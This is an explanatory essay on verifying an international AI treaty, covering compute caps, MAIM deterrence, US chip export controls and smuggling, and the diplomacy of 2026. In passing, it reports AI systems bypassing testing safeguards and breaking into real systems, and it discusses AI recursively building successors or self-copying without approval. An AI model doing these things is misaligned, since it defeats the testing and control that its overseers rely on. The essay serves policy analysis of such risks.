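In 2024 the research group Epoch AI estimated that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance in language models halves about every eight months. At that rate, a developer who obeys a fixed compute cap can, after two years, reach a level of performance that would have taken eight times as much compute at the start. After *t* months, the factor is 2^(*t*/8).

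The two-year figure is uncertain because Epoch's range for the halving time was roughly 5 to 14 months, which implies a reduction of anywhere from 3 to 28 times. The MIRI agreement is based on a threefold yearly fall, which gives a ninefold reduction over two years. All of these figures are extrapolations from past models, and Scher and colleagues warn that progress could speed up sharply if AI takes over AI research.

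DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model whose low cost surprised American officials in January 2025, took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP to train by Scher and colleagues' figures, four times the ceiling they propose. If the compute needed to match a given model halves every eight months, a developer could match DeepSeek-R1 two years later with 5 × 10^23 FLOP, which the agreement would allow with the inspectors' permission.

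Developers can also improve a model without a larger training run. A reasoning model works through a problem at length before it answers, so its owner can get better answers by using more compute each time it runs. That extra compute doesn't count towards a limit on training. Anthony Aguirre's plan, which also caps how fast a model may run, would cover some of it.

Distillation takes even less computing power. A developer trains a small model on a large model's answers, and the small model picks up much of the large one's ability. Training takes about six operations per parameter for each token, or fragment of text, so training a 32-billion-parameter model on 4 billion tokens of answers takes about 8 × 10^20 FLOP. That is less than a tenth of the level at which MIRI's monitoring begins. A strong model has to exist first, so distillation spreads dangerous abilities more than it creates them.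 It is a serious problem for any treaty that leaves today's best models in use.

A developer might also split a training run among sites too small to attract attention. The MIRI agreement requires owners to declare clusters of more than 16 H100s. Eight clusters of exactly 16, at the 8-bit speed used earlier, could reach 10^24 FLOP in about three months if the slow connections between them caused no delay. In practice they would cause some, but better methods for training across many sites would reduce it.

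Baker recommends lowering the threshold as methods improve. To keep up with compute requirements that halve every eight months, a ceiling of 10^24 FLOP would have to fall to 1.25 × 10^23 after two years and to about 2 × 10^21 after six. A single H100 could perform that much computation in just over three weeks at the same 8-bit speed. Starting at 10^26 FLOP would give inspectors about four and a half more years, but it would allow much more capable models from the start.

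Caps on the number or speed of chips would hold back the largest projects, but each remaining chip would still become more useful as methods improved. Only limits on research slow that improvement, which is why Scher and colleagues include them.

The history of nuclear weapons suggests that ideas are hard to control. Before the atomic bomb existed, the physicist Leo Szilárd urged colleagues to keep fission research secret, with limited success at best. Soviet spies later infiltrated the Manhattan Project. Hatz reports Toby Ord's conclusion that important AI ideas would leak even from a laboratory as closely guarded as Los Alamos. A ban on AI research would leave fewer new ideas to steal, but inspectors would still have to find people who continued the research in private.

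### Deterrence instead of inspection

In "Superintelligence Strategy" (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang borrowed a different idea from the Cold War. They described Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), named after mutual assured destruction, the nuclear stand-off in which neither side attacks because the other could still strike back. Under MAIM, a state that saw a rival racing towards superintelligence would sabotage the project, perhaps by secretly corrupting a training run, launching an open cyberattack or, as a last resort, bombing the data centres. If every state expected this, none would try to build superintelligence alone.

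The main red line in *Superintelligence Strategy* is an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems carry out AI research entirely on their own and build their successors. The paper proposes that rivals agree in advance on the steps of escalation, give each other some visibility into their data centres, and avoid hardening those data centres so heavily that sabotage becomes impossible.

IAPS's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* distinguishes the prediction that states will deter each other by threatening sabotage from the recommendation that they should. In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, Wildeford and Delaney examine only the prediction. They argue that a nuclear attack is unmistakable, while AI advances in small steps, none of which clearly warrants an attack.

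Detection is the first difficulty. In AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), Jason Ross Arnold imagines American analysts who see China stockpiling chips for a national cloud service and mistake it for a race to superintelligence. They might also miss a new method of building superintelligence that needed few extra chips. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, reply that under most projections, recursive self-improvement would take months or years to produce superintelligence, long enough for rivals to notice and act. David Abecassis, who helped write the MIRI agreement, thinks it could take days or weeks. Both estimates are guesses because nobody has seen the full process, and relying on the slower one would be reckless.

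Sabotage might also fail. Wildeford and Delaney point out that a country can rebuild a data centre, move its training elsewhere or put the machines underground. *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* (Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr, 2025) argues that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI targets in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons, a criticism Mazarr restates in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that the biggest data centres are too large and hot to bury easily, that AI companies' security is lax, and that states could block the chip supply for months or years.

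MAIM's proponents are probably right that a determined state could cause a great deal of disruption today. But MAIM depends on projects staying vulnerable. According to *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), security would have to be strong enough to keep out criminals and terrorists, yet weak enough for rival governments to watch and sabotage the work. Companies that improve their defences against thieves may unintentionally upset that balance. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) warns that if companies became very resistant to cyberattack, only the threat of missiles would remain.

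Escalation is the most serious problem. Wildeford and Delaney note that the 2018 US Nuclear Posture Review left open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. If the Chinese government believed this, it might prefer American superintelligence to the risk of nuclear war, and its threat of sabotage would then deter nobody. Rehman and his colleagues also ask why a state would give up its project to avoid losing it to sabotage, since the result is much the same. They fear that each side would watch the other so nervously that the result would be a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror".

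Hendrycks and Khoja reply that these dangers come from the race itself, and that states will consider sabotage whether or not anyone gives it a name. Clear warnings and agreed steps should then make a misjudged attack less likely. They also reject the comparison with nuclear retaliation because MAIM aims to stop a project early, and they give American action against Iran's nuclear programme as an example. Israel similarly bombed a Syrian reactor in 2007. But the United States and China both have nuclear weapons, which Iran and Syria did not.

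Mazarr proposes that the two countries promise not to attack each other's AI projects, closely monitor progress, and protect their infrastructure and societies. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) also favours resilience. These plans assume that no country will suddenly gain an unbeatable lead. Mazarr expects superintelligence to arrive gradually and unevenly, which would make a pre-emptive attack pointless as well as dangerous. If superintelligence arrived suddenly, a promise not to attack would be hard to keep.

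Hendrycks and Khoja accept that the more stable forms of MAIM need verification, and hope the threat of sabotage will persuade governments to agree to it. Those forms depend on many of the same inspections as a treaty, and the MIRI agreement, like MAIM, allows attacks on forbidden projects.

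## What have governments agreed to, and who opposes a treaty?

By December 2026 no country had agreed to let foreign inspectors check its AI data centres, which a treaty or a stable form of MAIM would require. Governments had signed declarations and opened talks. The United States had also spent four years trying to keep the best chips from China, and those restrictions are the closest thing to AI arms control that anyone has enforced.

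### Nonproliferation by one country

In October 2022 the US Commerce Department stopped sales to China of the fastest AI chips and the machines for making them. The first rules covered only chips that were both fast and able to exchange data quickly, so Nvidia sold China the H800, a version of the H100 with slower connections. Commerce closed this loophole a year later, but Chinese companies had already bought many H800s. DeepSeek used about 2,000 of them to train V3, the model on which it built R1.

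In January 2025, shortly before leaving office, the Biden administration issued the Diffusion Rule, which would have extended chip export licensing to the whole world. Close allies could have bought chips freely, most other countries would have had quotas, and China would have got none. The rule also required a licence to export the weights of closed models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP. Companies and allies protested, and in May 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule. It formally repealed most of the rule only in November 2026, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's note *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

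The administration blocked sales of the H20, a weaker chip made for the Chinese market, in April 2025 and allowed them again that summer. In December 2025 Trump approved sales of the much faster H200 to China. It was still the best chip China could buy under licence in November 2026, according to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

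Chinese companies could also rent chips in other countries. Since 19 November 2026, a rule has required a licence for chips going to any data centre that supplies companies from China, or from other countries under American arms embargoes, with more than the computing power of about 760 H100s. The limit is a total score of 12 million. Commerce scores each chip by multiplying its speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the number of bits in each operation, and an H100 scores about 15,800.

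At the speed assumed earlier for large clusters, 760 chips would perform about 2.6 × 10^24 FLOP in 100 days. That would exceed the MIRI ceiling but fall far short of a 10^26 FLOP run. Operators can't avoid the rule by splitting the chips between sites on one network, since linked data centres count together, according to Morrison Foerster. The rule also requires licences for most sales to Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil, where Commerce thinks buyers are more likely to pass chips on.

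### Smuggling

Nobody knows how many chips smugglers have moved. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated in 2025 that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand had reached China illegally the year before, with a median estimate of 140,000. If those 140,000 chips were all H100s in one place, they could carry out almost five runs of 10^26 FLOP at once.

Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told a Senate committee on 3 December 2026 that smugglers were getting computers with Nvidia chips into China, as Mollman (2026) reports in *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*. Senators pressed Huang about Megaspeed, a Singapore company that rents computing power to Chinese firms from data centres in Southeast Asia. Nvidia had tried to check its shipments there, but Huang got the impression that "they didn't want us to look at all the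 boxes". Nvidia then stopped selling to Megaspeed. Nvidia has found no proof that Megaspeed smuggled chips, and the Justice Department is still investigating, according to The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing* (2026).

The Commerce Department opened its own investigation of Megaspeed in 2024. ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (2026) reports that Trump suggested Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick may have delayed restrictions to avoid a "blow up" with China. If that is right, the United States held back from enforcing its own rules to preserve good relations. Members of an AI treaty would be tempted to do the same whenever inspectors found something diplomatically awkward.

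### New laws and an old power

Congress was close to tightening chip export controls in early December. Tim Scott, chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, backed adding a set of chip bills to the annual defence act (Political Wire, *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill*, 2026). One of them, the AI Overwatch Act, would ban for at least 18 months sales to China of chips as fast as Nvidia's Blackwell (Faisal, *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, 2026). Another would press allies such as the Netherlands and Japan to match American limits on selling chipmaking equipment.

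The Chip Security Act matters most for a treaty because it would require exporters to use some of the checks that treaty inspectors would need. The Commerce Department could choose from visits to data centres, statements by the companies, and the signal-delay method of locating chips. The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Nvidia staff told Bill Foster, a congressman who supports the bill, that they could meet the requirements, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026).

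The version that a House committee passed in March gives Commerce up to a year to impose the checks and describes the visits as "periodic". Laiba Rehman, who is not a lawyer, argues in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (2026) that the visits should be random or at very short notice, since an owner who knows the date can move the evidence, as nuclear inspectors learned in Iraq.

On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic, an American company, withdraw its two most advanced models, which were back in use on 1 July, according to Lawfare's "The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System" (October 2026). So a government can already take a frontier model off the market quickly without a treaty. But this works only on companies within its reach, and other countries had no say in the decision and no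 way to check it.

### What the controls have achieved

The controls have probably deprived China of a good deal of computing power. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that money had never been a problem for the company, but the ban on advanced chips was. Bessent thinks Chinese chipmakers are "probably many years behind", though as an official in charge of the policy he has a motive to think so. The controls have not kept China out of frontier AI. MIRI estimated in 2025 that the nearest Chinese company was only about six months behind.

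The chip controls do give Washington something to trade. CSIS's *Unpacking President Trump's Visit to China*, written after a summit in May 2026, judges that Beijing wants to forestall new controls. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* lists the chip controls among the issues that US-China talks have to address. But the controls cause resentment. When the chip bills moved forward in July, the Chinese government denounced them as a threat to global supply chains (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*).

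Unlike the NPT, US chip export controls offer China nothing in return. Most Chinese commentators believe that more restrictions will push the country's firms towards self-sufficiency, according to Asia Times. Bessent reported few Chinese orders even for the H200s that China is allowed to buy. Chip tracking is practical because only a few companies make advanced chips, and foreign inspectors will lose that advantage if China builds its own supply. A treaty would then need China's cooperation from the factory onwards, after the United States had spent years trying to shut those factories out.

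### Why the UN's advisers did not propose an agency

António Guterres spoke favourably of an IAEA for AI in June 2023 and set up a High-level Advisory Body on AI that autumn. Its 39 members considered an international agency in their final report, *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024), but decided not to recommend one yet because experts disagreed too much about which risks were serious. They were also more worried that most of the world had no part in the discussion. They looked at seven international AI initiatives outside the UN and found that seven countries belonged to all of them and 118 belonged to none.

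They therefore proposed a scientific panel, a regular policy dialogue, a fund for poorer countries and a small office in the UN Secretariat. They wrote that states might need an institution that could monitor, verify and enforce if the risks became more serious and more concentrated.

The General Assembly created the panel and the dialogue in August 2025 and gave them no power to inspect anything. The United States still objected. A month later it told the Security Council that it rejected international control of AI, and in February 2026 it and Paraguay cast the only votes against appointing the panel's members.

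### Scientists and red lines

Some of the pressure for an agreement comes from Track II dialogues, in which experts meet unofficially to prepare the way for diplomats. The best known are the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), which began in England in October 2023 and bring together leading Chinese and Western scientists, including Turing Award winners Andrew Yao and Yoshua Bengio. In Beijing in March 2024, participants proposed red lines that no AI system should cross, such as copying or improving itself without human approval, or helping anyone build weapons of mass destruction. At later meetings in Venice and Shanghai, they called for research on verification and for red lines that states could check.

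The Global Call for AI Red Lines, presented at the UN in September 2025, asked governments to reach an international agreement on red lines for AI, with robust enforcement, by the end of 2026. It left the choice of red lines to governments. More than 200 prominent people signed it, including ten Nobel laureates.

Governments had not met that target by 5 December 2026 and were not publicly negotiating anything that would. Trump and Xi Jinping were due to meet once more before the deadline, at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December, but AsiaOne expected tariffs to dominate. IDAIS has shown that Chinese and Western scientists can agree on a list, but their governments have been slower to adopt it.

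### The diplomacy of autumn 2026

On 21 September the leaders of Norway and Finland published a short statement, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026). They cite recent cases in which AI systems bypassed testing safeguards and broke into real systems. They ask companies to accept mandatory testing before release, and governments to share reports of serious incidents. They also ask UN members to "explore creating an international institution" that could set standards, "enable verification" and convene states when AI crosses certain capability thresholds.

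The signatories represented the European Commission and twenty countries, including Germany, Canada, South Africa and Singapore. None of the five permanent members of the UN Security Council signed. The signatories promise only to explore an institution that enables verification, and such an institution might just develop methods for others to use. Still, heads of government had put verification of AI in a joint text, which the UN's advisers had thought premature two years earlier.

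Trump rejected international control of AI at the United Nations that autumn. He repeated this to Asian and Pacific leaders in November, as EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reports. His administration has been more willing to hold bilateral talks with China. Trump and Xi agreed in May to hold talks on AI, and officials held the first round in September during trade negotiations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026).

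After Xi's visit to Washington later that month, the White House announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and a channel for the two sides to alert each other to serious incidents. The administration uses "super intelligence" to mean AI in general, so the talks are not necessarily about superintelligence. Berkowitz (2026) notes in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that neither government had said what kind of incident would call for an alert. In mid-November it was still unclear who would staff the channel or what would follow a warning, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

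Both governments had promised another round of the dialogue in November. On 10 November Bessent said the leaders' meeting in Shenzhen would advance the dialogue and that he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). There is no public sign that the round took place. Neither the official Chinese account of the Shenzhen meeting, in Xiong (2026), *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations*, nor Bessent's reported remarks after the trip mention one. Officials may have met privately, or they may have postponed the round.

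Bessent said that Trump and Xi had agreed at the Shenzhen meeting on 19 November that neither side should launch a major military operation without a human involved in the decision. This would go beyond a 2024 understanding between Joe Biden and Xi, which covered only the use of nuclear weapons. But in the Chinese account, Xi called more vaguely for AI to remain "under human control", with no mention of a military agreement. Neither country has explained how it would know whether the other was keeping to such an agreement.

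Ten days earlier in Paris, six governments had joined ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, in a declaration on AI safety. The six were France and five countries that had signed the September call. In the *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (Prime Minister of Canada, 2026), they promised a common framework for evaluating frontier models and agreed to publish their less sensitive results in a standard format. They also committed to safety standards overseen by national authorities, with independent evaluation.

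| Measure | Who accepted it | Binding? | Inspection? |
|---|---|---|---|
| US chip export controls | United States alone | Yes, on companies that handle the chips | Some site visits by US officials |
| Norwegian-Finnish call | 20 countries and the European Commission | No | Asks UN members to explore verification |
| US-China dialogue and incident channel | Both governments | No | None announced |
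| Paris declaration | 6 countries and 10 companies | No | Independent evaluation under national authorities |
| Shenzhen understanding | Both leaders, by the American account | No | None announced |

The Council of Europe's 2024 convention on AI is binding on the states that ratify it. It protects human rights and democracy but does not limit how powerful a model anyone may train.

### The case against a treaty

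Open-source developers publish their models' weights so that anyone can run, study and change them, and a cap on training would limit how good those models could become. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, argue that regulators should ask how much more harm people could do with an open model than with a search engine or a closed model. They found too little evidence to tell for most kinds of misuse. Open models also let outside researchers look for faults, and they give countries without a large AI industry something to build on.

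Supporters of a treaty reply that nobody can withdraw a published model that later proves dangerous. Evidence about the models of 2024 is also a poor guide to much stronger ones. A high threshold would not affect most open models, but MIRI's would prohibit successors to the best of them, so the open-source objection to that draft is valid on that point. The objection also matters diplomatically, because Chinese companies publish many of the strongest open models.

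Other critics fear that controls would concentrate power. Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the research and teaching group fast.ai, argued in 2023 that strict controls would leave advanced AI to a few organisations that society could not then restrain. The AI researcher Andrew Ng accused large companies of stoking fears of extinction to avoid competing with open source.

Ng's complaint applies more to licensing than to a ban. Large companies can afford lawyers and audits that would put a small rival out of business, but a ban on big training runs would hurt the largest companies most. The Paris signatories also included Hugging Face and Mistral, which depend on open models, though they had promised little that would burden them.

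Howard's worry is harder to answer, especially for plans that give one joint laboratory a monopoly. Supporters can say that the race is concentrating power anyway, and that a treaty would at least put that power under rules. But governments may disagree over who should write those rules. India has always refused to join the NPT because it gives five countries privileges that others lack, and many governments could object to MIRI's council of two for the same reason.

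Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, prefer resilience to nonproliferation. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they argue that AI will change society over decades, as electricity did, because people and institutions adopt new tools slowly. They think nonproliferation is nearly unenforceable, since the knowledge is widespread and training keeps getting cheaper. They also think it would make society brittle, because everyone would depend on a few guarded models and have little protection once one leaked. They would strengthen defences where the harm occurs, for instance by using AI to find and fix software flaws before attackers exploit them. They also favour incident reporting and whistleblower protection, which would be useful whoever is right about superintelligence.

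Much of what governments agreed in autumn 2026 is closer to this programme than to arms control. Supporters of a treaty mostly accept the measures themselves, but argue that resilience works by learning from failures, and nobody can learn from one that kills everyone or ends human control. They also argue that a cap on training would give more time to build the defences. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that AI can produce such a failure suddenly, so here too the case for a treaty depends on how likely one thinks such a failure is.

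The last group expects rivals to cheat. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in *Situational Awareness* (2024) that governments worried enough about superintelligence to sign a treaty would also believe that a lead of a few months could be decisive, so each would be tempted to break the treaty first. Bessent calls the American lead the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models that attackers already use.

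The Soviet biological weapons programme supports these critics' case, but the record of inspections under the INF Treaty counts against it. Chip smuggling is weaker evidence than it looks, because China never agreed to the American export rules. China also has reason to doubt the United States, which withdrew from both the INF Treaty and the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran and has reversed its chip policy several times since 2025. Inspectors could reassure each side about the other's largest data centres, but they could not guarantee that the next American president would keep the treaty.
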